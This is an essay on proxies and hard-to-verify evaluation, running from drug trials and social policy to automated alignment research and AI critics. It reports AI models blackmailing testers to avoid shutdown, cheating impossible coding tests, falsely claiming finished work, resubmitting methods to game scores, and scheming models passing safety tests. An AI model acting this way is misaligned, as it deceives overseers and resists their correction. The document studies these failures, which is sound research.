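When the outcome that matters is slow or rare, medical researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint, a proxy they expect to predict that outcome. The best-known failure of this approach involved heart attack survivors, who often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Survivors with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so many doctors prescribed them in the 1980s, expecting to save lives.

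The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test whether drugs that suppress extra heartbeats also prevent deaths. Researchers first tried the drugs on each patient and continued only with patients whose extra beats, the proxy, fell by at least 80%. They then randomly assigned these patients to a placebo or to the drug that had suppressed their extra beats.

| After ten months on average | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
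|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from any cause | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| Deaths from disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |

The drugs caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them, mostly from the kind of rhythm disturbance the drugs were meant to prevent. The trial's planners had expected so little harm that they originally designed the main statistical test to detect only a benefit. The trial stopped both drugs in April 1989 but continued with a third, moricizine. In a later phase, 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest during their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 without it.

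A treatment's effect on an outcome has two parts:

total effect = effect through the proxy + effect by every other route

The link between extra heartbeats and death came from patients who weren't taking the drugs, so it didn't show whether suppressing the extra beats with drugs would prevent deaths. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signals that make the heart contract, and in a damaged heart this can start a fatal rhythm. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition under which a surrogate is valid only if, once you know its value, knowing which treatment a patient received doesn't help you predict the outcome. Extra heartbeats fail this condition badly, because the patients on the drugs had fewer of them and died more often.

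Some proxies are much better, such as the amount of HIV in the blood. Years of trials and follow-up show that drugs that keep the virus almost undetectable prolong life. But this evidence comes from drugs already tested in people. It is a weaker guide if an AI proposes a drug that works in a new way, because the drug may also cause harm in a new way. Training an AI to improve the proxy would also add selection pressure that makes a flawed measure worse, and the proxy in the heart trial failed even without that pressure.

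### How often promising drugs fail

Companies test a drug in cells and animals before giving it to people, so every candidate that enters human trials already looks good to experts who have seen laboratory results. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, and its partners counted how many moved from each stage to the next between 2011 and 2020:

| Stage | Main question | Share that moved on |
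|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe enough, and at what dose? | 52.0% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to help patients? | 28.9% |
| Phase III | Does it help in large trials? | 57.8% |
| Regulatory review | Does the evidence justify approval? | 90.6% |

Multiplying these gives 7.9%, so about 12 of every 13 candidates fail. Companies drop some because of cost or competition, which doesn't show that the drug was bad. But the biggest loss comes in Phase II, usually the first serious test of whether the drug helps anyone. This is strong evidence that drug proposals that look good to experts usually don't work, even when the experts have more to go on than the text.

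AI may have improved the early stages more than the later ones. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted drug candidates that were discovered with AI and had completed trials by the end of 2023. In Phase I, 21 of 24 succeeded, which is well above the usual rate. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is close to the usual rate, though with only ten drugs the true Phase II rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%. Still, it would make sense for AI to be better at designing molecules that the body tolerates than at finding out which biological process to interfere with, because chemists can quickly measure many of the properties relevant to tolerability.

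### Proteins that a laboratory can test in weeks

Other biological questions have quick answers. To test whether a protein binds to a target, a laboratory can fix the target to a surface, wash the protein over it and measure how much sticks. The usual measure of strength is the dissociation constant:

K_D = [free protein] × [free target] / [bound pairs]

The brackets stand for concentrations. K_D equals the concentration of free protein at which half of the target is bound, so a lower value means tighter binding. Once the laboratory has made the protein, measuring K_D takes hours, and a persuasive description of the design does not affect the result.

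In 2025, Pacesa and colleagues reported that between 10% and 100% of the designs they tested from an AI method called BindCraft bound, depending on the target. The same year, Chai Discovery, a start-up, said it had tested up to 20 antibody designs against each of 52 targets and found at least one that bound for half of the targets. The company said it took less than two weeks to go from design to laboratory result. That is fast enough for people to learn how far to trust a design program, and for developers to use real results to improve it.

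An enzyme must speed up a reaction, not just bind a molecule. Lauko and colleagues (2025) used AI to design serine hydrolases, which use water to break certain chemical bonds, and measured how fast they worked. They also determined the structures of several by X-ray crystallography and found that the atoms were typically within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their predicted positions. Earlier designs had often completed the first step of the reaction and then stopped. Measuring the reaction rate reveals this failure, which someone reading the design could easily miss.

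Since 1994, a competition called CASP has given protein structure prediction an unusually fair test. Every two years, its organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, and teams predict them from the sequence alone. Solving a structure can take months or longer, but the laboratories have already done that work, so the teams don't have to wait for it. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median score of about 92 out of 100.

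A fast test may cover only a small part of what people want. Vázquez Torres and colleagues (2025) used AI to design proteins that block snake toxins, and some of them protected mice from a lethal dose. Testing survival in mice comes much closer to testing a medicine than measuring binding does. But real venom contains many toxins, and a person might reach hospital hours after the bite or react badly to the protein.

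Even when an enzyme works, people can disagree about who discovered it. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (Reuters, September 2026) reported the company's claim. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times) gave the account of a Copenhagen group, which says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. Laboratory tests can establish what the enzymes do, but determining how much Claude contributed would require comparing what the researchers told it with what it added. If the researchers had supplied the main idea, a successful experiment would confirm that idea but reveal little about the AI's ability to find new ones.

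### Two drugs found with AI

Rentosertib has probably come further than any other drug for which AI both picked the biological target and designed the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years. In a trial in China, published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, 71 patients took either the drug on one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety.

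The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) in the 17 on placebo. The difference is 118.7 ml, but combining the two intervals gives a rough range of −11 to 249 ml, which just includes no effect. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea.

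This result is encouraging because the disease normally reduces lung capacity. But lung capacity is a proxy for living longer and feeling better, and 12 weeks is short. A larger, longer trial is needed to show whether the improvement is real and whether it lasts.

Another AI-assisted project shows why the longer trial matters. Recursion used machine learning on images of cells to pick REC-994, an existing compound, as a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain. After a year of treatment, scans suggested the higher dose was shrinking the clusters, though patients didn't report feeling better. With more follow-up the trend disappeared, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Someone judging by the first year's scans would probably have continued developing it.

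### Diagnosis beyond human ability

Medicine also has the opposite problem, in which a good answer looks bad. Developers often test a diagnostic AI on expert-labelled scans. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, asks what happens when an AI can detect a cancer that no human can.

Suppose radiologists find cancer in 50 of 1,000 scans. An AI marks the same 50 and another 20, where the tumours are real but too faint for people to see. Those 20 count as false alarms when the AI is tested against the radiologists' labels, so only 71% of its positive results appear correct. A weaker system that copies the radiologists exactly would score 100%. If developers train on the same labels, they will teach the better system to ignore the 20 tumours. People would discover the error only if doctors later recognised cancer in those patients and somebody went back to compare the diagnoses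 with the AI's results. Manheim thinks it unlikely that anyone would make that comparison.

Hospitals keep old scans, and researchers have used them to test AI models. Mukherjee and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic (2022) collected CT scans taken 3 to 36 months before patients were diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. Their best model gave a random scan from this group a higher score than a random normal scan 98% of the time. Radiologists managed 66%, where chance would be 50%. The researchers knew the right answers from the patients' later diagnoses, so the test didn't depend on anyone seeing the tumour.

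But these scans came from a sample in which more than a third of the patients had cancer. The model also flagged about 10% of normal scans. If only one in 1,000 people had a hidden tumour, about 99 of every 100 flagged scans would be false alarms, so a hospital couldn't simply run the model on everyone.

Cotra suggests a similar use of hindsight in the appendix to *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers could train one stock-picking model on feedback from analysts who have AI help, and another on which stocks rose over a year. If the second did much better, the analysts' feedback evidently wasn't bringing out everything the first model could do. The same comparison would work with radiologists' labels and later diagnoses. Cotra wants to use outcomes to check methods of improving human judgement, but finds it "scary" to train models entirely on outcomes.

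Researchers can also plan the follow-up in advance. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial established that AI support didn't lead to many more missed cancers. AI support also greatly reduced radiologists' workload.

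Finding a cancer is still a proxy for helping the patient, since some tumours would never have caused trouble. Around 2000, many South Koreans began having ultrasound scans of the thyroid gland. By 2011 the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis was about 15 times its 1993 level, but the death rate had hardly changed. Most of the people diagnosed had real tumours but gained nothing from learning about them. Many had surgery and then needed hormone pills for life. An AI that finds smaller tumours could make this worse even if all its diagnoses were correct.

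Treatment is harder to assess than diagnosis. Manheim points out that doctors would reject a recommendation they believe is harmful, even if the AI were right. An old scan can show that the AI was right about a tumour, but no record shows how a patient would have fared on a drug they never took. Before AI, for example, doctors long avoided giving beta-blockers to patients with heart failure, because the drugs make the heart beat less forcefully and these patients' hearts were already too weak. When the CIBIS-II trial tested a beta-blocker in 2,647 patients with heart failure, 11.8% died on the drug and 17.3% on placebo. Experts had made the opposite mistake in the extra-heartbeats case, and it took a randomised trial to reveal each mistake.

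### A toxin blocker and a dementia drug

The four questions about specifications and tests have very different answers within biology:

| Question | A protein that binds one snake toxin | A drug to prevent dementia in healthy 50-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Is the specification complete? | Nearly: it names the toxin and the K_D | No: people must decide which harms are acceptable for how much benefit |
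| Is there an outcome test? | Yes, a binding measurement | Yes, but only a very long trial covers most of what matters |
| How fast and repeatable is it? | Days or weeks, with many designs at once | A decade or more, and hard to repeat |
| Can people survive a failed trial? | Yes, the laboratory just discards the protein | Most can, but some participants may suffer permanent harm |

People can let an AI propose thousands of toxin blockers without understanding any of them, because lab tests will identify the ones that don't bind. For the dementia drug, they will be tempted to use a faster measure, such as the amount of amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Amyloid has some value as a proxy. The antibody lecanemab removes it and slowed patients' decline, though only by 0.45 points on an 18-point scale over 18 months. But those patients already had symptoms,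 so the result doesn't show that removing amyloid from healthy people would prevent dementia.

A well-run trial at least limits the damage from a bad drug. Participants agree to take the risk, and an independent committee watches the results and can stop the trial early, as happened with the heart drugs. Patients have less of this protection once a drug is approved for general sale on the basis of a proxy. In June 2021, the US drug regulator approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid, although none of its outside advisers had voted that the evidence showed the drug worked. The manufacturer, Biogen, abandoned the drug in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

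## Social policy and AI safety research

The commenter who replied to Wentworth in 2021 was worried about biology, and certainly about social problems. A government that adopts a bad policy often has no comparison group, may wait years for a result, and may disagree with its critics about what would count as success. AI safety research has some of the same difficulties. When people can't run a decisive test, they have to rely on arguments, and AI is already good at arguing. In the persuasion experiments, it beat champion debaters on UK policy.

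### Scared Straight

In the late 1970s, men serving life sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey shouted at visiting teenagers about what prison would do to them, hoping to frighten them away from crime. The documentary *Scared Straight!* followed 17 of the teenagers and reported that 16 stayed out of trouble for the next three months. The film won an Academy Award in 1979, and more than 30 other places in the United States copied the programme.

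A rater who read the proposal would have found a lot to like. The visits cost little, the reasoning was plausible, and the programme came with a success rate of 94%. But a success rate isn't an effect:

effect = what happens with the policy − what would have happened without it

The second term is the counterfactual, which nobody can observe for the same teenager. If nine in ten of these teenagers would have stayed out of trouble for three months without seeing the prison, that would be 15 or 16 of the 17.

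James Finckenauer, a criminologist at Rutgers University, compared 46 teenagers who visited Rahway with 35 who didn't. Over the next six months, 41% of the visitors committed new offences, compared with 11% of the others. His random assignment partly broke down, so this study alone is weak evidence. But Anthony Petrosino and colleagues later combined seven trials of similar programmes and found that the visits raised the odds of offending about 1.7-fold. If 30% of a group would have offended without a visit, that means about 42% would offend after one. It isn't clear why the visits had this effect. They still stayed popular, and in 2011 an American television channel started a new series about them.

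### Why most policies are harder to test

Researchers could test Scared Straight because they could assign individual teenagers to the programme or to a control group and wait a few months. Economists can't observe how the same country would have fared with a different pension age. They can compare a country that raised its pension age with a neighbour that didn't, but the two will differ in many other ways, and there may be only one such pair.

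Some effects also take a generation to appear. From 1994, the US programme Moving to Opportunity used a lottery to offer some families in public housing a voucher for a home in a less poor neighbourhood. About 4,600 families in five cities took part. Ten to fifteen years later, adults in the voucher group earned no more than adults in the control group. In 2015, Raj Chetty, Nathaniel Hendren and Lawrence Katz found from tax records that children who had moved before they were 13 earned about 31% more in their mid-twenties. The programme would have looked like a failure if judged by earnings in 2010.

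Others might already have called it a success, because the adults, mostly mothers, were less likely to have diabetes or extreme obesity and reported being happier. The trial measured these outcomes, but it couldn't show how much happiness is worth a given amount of lost income or public money.

A policy can also change the conditions under which it worked. In the 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned more than 11,000 young pupils to classes of different sizes, and those in classes of 13 to 17 learned more than those in classes of 22 to 25. In 1996, California began paying all its schools to cut early-grade classes to 20 pupils, which created a need for tens of thousands of extra teachers. Within about two years, the share of early-grade teachers without full credentials rose from about 2% to more than 12%, and some experienced teachers left poor districts for richer ones. Test scores went up,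 but the state's evaluators found only limited evidence that smaller classes were responsible, because nearly every school had joined so quickly that few were left for comparison. The Tennessee trial was sound, but it had tested small classes without a statewide shortage of teachers.

### Letters and forecasts

Small changes are much easier to test. The UK tax authority, for example, sent differently worded reminders to more than 100,000 people who were late paying their tax. The most effective wording told them that most people pay on time and that they were in the minority who hadn't. It raised the share who paid within 23 days by about five percentage points. An AI could write a thousand such letters, and the tax authority could choose among them by counting payments, regardless of what officials thought of the wording. Someone would still have to check that the chosen letter doesn't work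 by frightening people who owe nothing into paying.

Forecasts are another exception. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the Brier score is

(p − x)²

where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time. In a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015, some volunteers did well year after year on questions about world politics. People can judge an AI in the same way, by its record over hundreds of questions, without having to find its reasoning convincing.

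Policymakers usually need conditional forecasts. Suppose an AI predicts 5% unemployment if a law passes and 6% if it doesn't. We will observe only one of these outcomes, so nobody can directly score the law's predicted effect, which is the difference between the two forecasts. A good record on other questions is a reason to trust the AI's estimate, though a weaker one than a trial of the law would be.

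### When judges want different things

Even if trials and forecasts told everyone exactly what a policy would do, people could still disagree about whether to adopt it. In 2021, the commenter who had raised abortion as a problem for sandwiching extended that objection. The commenter imagined a method that turns feedback from opponents of abortion into a pro-choice model. Researchers then use the same method on the pro-choice experts and get a model that favours legalising infanticide. The commenter asked whether the experts may object, or whether everyone has to accept that the model has surpassed them.

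Two fully informed judges may still apply different standards, in which case a proposal has no single quality. Experts who grade it can report only how good it is by their own standards.

Wentworth answered that whether AI turns out well or disastrously depends mostly on values that people don't usually think of as moral questions. The commenter had listed questions that moral experts would dispute, such as how much of one's income to give to charity. Wentworth thought that if an AI is stuck on questions like these, people have already mostly won, because such an AI is unlikely to flood a room to fill a cauldron, or to give its user a heart attack in the hope that they will fall on the approval button. He thinks the vast majority of human values are like the ones that rule out these actions, so obvious that people don't think of them until someone points them out, and that nobody can assume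 an AI will share them.

The commenter replied that developers couldn't mostly succeed just by training a language model to discuss ethics. Wentworth agreed, but didn't see why it mattered. He said that such training wouldn't teach a model that someone who asks for fusion power probably also wants a generator that nobody can turn into a bomb. He added that if developers aligned an AI to what one randomly chosen person wants, the result would probably be reasonably good, and would at least avoid nearly all the risk of catastrophe.

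He gave no argument for that last claim, and people who disagreed with the chosen person might not find the result reasonably good. But his main answer seems right for safety. Everyone on an expert panel would object to the flooded room, so grading by experts can work if they notice what the AI is about to do. In the fusion scenario, the user knew that bombs were bad but didn't ask about them. Social policy is different because disputed values are often a large part of the question. Experts can grade an AI's prediction of how many children will earn more after a move, but voters may reasonably want to decide for themselves how much that gain is worth.

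### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

AI companies increasingly use AI agents to research how to make AI safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this could lead people to trust a dangerous AI even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything. All four authors work at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which, over many rounds, human researchers and the current generation of agents study how to align the next generation. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys the new agent, which helps assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first agent isn't scheming. They focus on assessments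 that look convincing but are wrong, and set aside the case in which researchers know they have failed to find a solution.

Bowkis and colleagues adopt a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks from Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, but people may still judge it well. For example, anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down a rule for it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

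Safety research includes several of these tasks. Researchers can't safely put a powerful AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does, so they measure proxies, such as how honestly it answers test questions or how a weaker model behaves. Judging what the results imply for the real system is fuzzy even when every experiment is crisp. Work that looks crisp can also contain fuzzy choices. For example, an agent that attacks a model to find weaknesses has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to interpret each transcript and which results to report.

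### Errors that survive review

Human researchers make mistakes on these tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to find. One reason is that agents trained on reviewers' verdicts learn to avoid only the errors that reviewers catch. The reviewers then find fewer mistakes, just as they would if the research were getting better.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read the name. This is easy to fix once someone notices it. But models can sometimes identify a text's author from clues that people don't see, so a model could also recognize a test from details that a reviewer wouldn't think to check.

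Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that developers published in April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished. The developers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, but nobody has a known correct answer to check against when judging whether the next model is scheming.

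Even a collection of correct papers can mislead people who misjudge how closely the papers depend on each other. Suppose researchers start with a 20% chance that a model is scheming and then read ten papers, each reporting a test that the model passed. An honest model always passes such a test, and a scheming model passes half the time. If the tests are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and that a scheming model passes every test if it is false. A scheming model then passes all ten with probability

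q = 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101

and the chance that the model is scheming is

0.2q / (0.8 + 0.2q) ≈ 2.5%

This is about a hundred times higher. Ninety more papers with the same assumption would only reduce it to 2.4%, much as adding raters can't remove an error that all raters share. Agents that share weights and training data may repeat one another's assumptions, and reviewers may not know which assumptions those are. A very large number of papers would also make the connections harder to trace.

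### Learning from failure

Scientists have often misjudged fuzzy questions and recovered. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and they abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Bowkis and colleagues think safety research can't rely on this kind of correction, because a developer who trusts a mistaken assessment may deploy a misaligned AI before anyone finds the mistake.

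*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain. Developers who want an AI to make money can let it trade with pretend money, then trade with real money, then run a company. Each step gives more direct evidence and risks more, but the project could survive several failures even at the last step. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a superintelligent AI and see what happens. The safest would be to ask people whether its research looks good, which is the measure Wentworth distrusted. Griffin asks whether there is a useful test between these two.

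People can clearly correct some failures after they happen, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. The argument is strongest for an AI that could prevent people from correcting it. Griffin accepts that a lot depends on how much today's experiments teach us about such systems, and on whether AI improves gradually or in jumps. If it improves gradually, people may see milder versions of a failure first.

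If people can't supply good ratings for hard fuzzy tasks, developers can train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But as Bowkis and colleagues point out, researchers can't confirm this without judging the new tests, which was the original problem. They would need either a theory that reliably predicts which skills carry over or a way to improve human judgement, perhaps by splitting up questions or having AI systems debate them.

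### The case for automating it

Leike is much more hopeful. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he claims that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce. He accepts that checking is sometimes harder. For example, it is easier to write your signature than to tell whether a given scribble is yours.

*Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2026) argues that people need an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it well. They don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. Leike proposed the same plan in an earlier post, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. He expects people to be able to follow such a researcher's work, because it will be at a human level and in their own field. If humans could eventually have solved the rest of the problem, the AI can solve it too, and faster.

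He also thinks researchers have made much of the field measurable. In one line of work, a weak model supervises the training of a stronger one, and researchers calculate the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model's score − weak model's score) / (best possible score − weak model's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that AI agents outperformed human researchers on this problem. One reader of Leike's essay doubted that the score measures the difficulty of supervising a stronger AI. Where no measure exists, Leike suggests writing a detailed scoring guide and refining it until agents can't easily exploit it. Agents could also try many ideas, discard the poor ones and repeat the best results several times.

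Leike's evidence includes Anthropic's own models. In early 2025, these models would blackmail people in tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this behaviour, and Leike says its rate fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. But he describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, though it focused its research on supervising them for much of 2025.

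One commenter objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while agents built from one model will make the same ones. Leike agreed that this is a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice shared errors and instruct the agents to avoid them. That works only for errors people can notice, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on approval tends to leave the errors people can't notice. Leike reasonably expects people to understand a human-level researcher's work, but people can understand a paper well and still overlook a mistake in it.

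### Experiments, proofs and thinking about it

*Can we safely automate alignment research*, by the philosopher Carlsmith, argues that how well people can judge research depends on its kind. Some research aims to improve a single number, such as how often a model resists manipulation. Other research is like ordinary science. People must interpret the results, but they can test an interpretation with another experiment or a formal argument. Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging both kinds. Conceptual research can't be checked in either of these ways, so people can only think about it and argue. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, so this group includes parts of social policy as well as parts of safety research.

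He would therefore automate the experimental research first. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to supervise AI and inspect its internal workings, and people could use the best methods to judge the conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building a trustworthy AI researcher needs no major conceptual advances that experiments can't test, but he expects the later path to superintelligence to need some. He also says that people should judge how an AI produces research as well as the research itself. We often trust a colleague's paper partly because we have good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, and we may find it harder to get good reason to think the same of an AI.

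Carlsmith takes some comfort in other industries' need to evaluate AI's work, because it means companies will put a lot of effort into evaluating it well. A commenter under the essay replied that companies can automate most jobs without learning to judge work in advance, because they can wait to see what fails. People eventually notice when code that cheats its tests doesn't work, or when a bad head of marketing brings in no customers. The commenter argued that alignment is one of the exceptions, along with designing bridges. This seems a strong objection, though companies have some reason to judge expensive projects before they fail.

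Carlsmith's view differs less from that of Bowkis and colleagues than it first appears. He agrees that someone must combine the experiments into an estimate of risk, and that this is at least partly conceptual, but he thinks people may be able to do it without much help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues think it is one of the steps where a serious error is most likely to go unnoticed, whoever does it.

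### Ten measured failures

The best recent evidence for optimism comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They picked ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and inventing claims that a source doesn't support, and for each one chose a small open model to repair. For up to 48 hours, teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and shared their results. Each attempt could use one processor for about half an hour. The agents weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions.

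Chen and colleagues measured each failure with three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score a method had closed. A method that raised a model's score from 60% to 90%, for example, closed three-quarters of the gap. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57% but the geometric mean is 40%. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

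The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. According to Anthropic, these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also did better than no treatment in almost all of the simulated conversations in which another AI tried to provoke bad behaviour. These results are evidence that the agents had done more than learn the benchmarks. This success seems to have depended on using several benchmarks, because methods that agents developed on only one didn't carry over.

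Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. But the researchers had at most eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' best method was the top scorer of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say the comparison isn't direct and that taking the best of so many noisy scores inflates the result. Anthropic's headline figures for deception, 85% for the agents and 20% for the humans, compare the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%.

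In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, it had spent those hours trying to raise its score on the same kind of simulated conversations used to measure the 65%, so matching the released model's score wouldn't show that the two models were equally safe in other ways.

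A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, which is the simplest form of selection for error. None of the 39 became a reported result. We don't know how much cheating the monitor missed. The monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because this model's cheating still tends to show up in its written reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

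The study measured clearly defined versions of problems that people had already recognised. The benchmarks and simulated conversations are proxies for how a model behaves in use, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. A method may also have damaged abilities they didn't measure. They first called the paper *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", fits the evidence better.

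The study also could not show whether agents can find failures that nobody has described, or whether they can judge if a body of evidence shows that a new model is safe to deploy. Agents need a score to measure their progress, and very rare or entirely new failures don't provide one. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the histories of earlier generations to predict which failures the next generation will have. People could score those predictions once the next generation exists, but the histories contain only the failures that somebody found.

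## Helping human judges with critics, debate and held-out experts

The agents that repaired known failures could measure their success on benchmarks. Where no benchmark exists and people's unaided judgement is too weak, researchers have tried to improve that judgement. Most of their methods rely on Christiano's point, from the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, that a flaw is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once someone points it out. An AI could therefore search for flaws, so that people only have to confirm them.

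As a commenter objected, confirming the reported flaws doesn't establish that none remain. Suppose half of an AI's proposals have a serious flaw, and a critic finds the flaw in 90% of those. If the critic reports nothing, the chance that the proposal is flawed is still

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

That is much better than 50%. But if developers train the AI to get its proposals past this critic, the critic will miss a larger share of the remaining flaws. If it then finds only 40% of them, a proposal it doesn't flag still has a 38% chance of being flawed.

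The commenter added that repairs can conflict. It is trivial to design a medical test with no false positives, or one with no false negatives, but very hard to design one with neither. Fixing each reported flaw in turn might therefore never produce a sound design.

### AI critics

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. People who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working without them, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone.

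Imaginary bugs matter because Christiano's point covers only correct reports. If a critic reports twenty security holes and only two are real, the judge has to work out that the other eighteen are harmless, which may be as hard as reviewing the code.

A critique can also influence judges through what it leaves out. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small pilot in which four people rated a research paper using the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The averages are similar, but there was much less disagreement, perhaps because all four were considering the same list of issues. One reviewer who consulted the paper itself worried that the critique might be biased, while the AI gave its own critique an 8 and found nothing wrong with it.

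To test whether critics identify real flaws, researchers need flawed solutions whose errors experts have already marked. In a later version of their paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) provide these for medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language. They asked models whether each solution was correct and, if not, what was wrong with it. The table below shows how often the best model and human experts named the marked error.

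| Flawed material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for bad reasons | 40% | 26% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |

The comparison with experts is rough. The figure for medical exam questions comes from a single clinician, while several clinicians produced the answer key, and experts often disagree about exactly what is wrong with an argument. The models are also at least a year old. The most useful result for judging AI is probably the low score on arguments that reach the right verdict for bad reasons. Both models and people are much worse at finding an error when the conclusion is true.

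Recchia and colleagues also found that some models were good at recognising flawed solutions but bad at naming the flaw. On one set of science questions, for example, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as stronger models did but was worse at naming the flaw. A critic like that is little help to a human judge, who can't confirm a flaw without knowing what it is. The study tested models working alone, so it doesn't show how much their critiques would help people.

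### Answers that stand until a critic breaks them

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, turn the idea of confirming flaws into a way of comparing models on questions with no answer key. They call an answer *critique-resilient* if none of a given set of critics can produce a specific objection that a judge with limited time confirms. The method, critique-resilient benchmarking, works as follows:

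1. One model writes a question and its own answer.
2. The other models try to find an error in that answer or show that the question makes no sense. One confirmed objection removes the question.
3. A second model answers the question.
4. The question's author accepts this answer or submits a critique that identifies an error, or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check in reasonable time.
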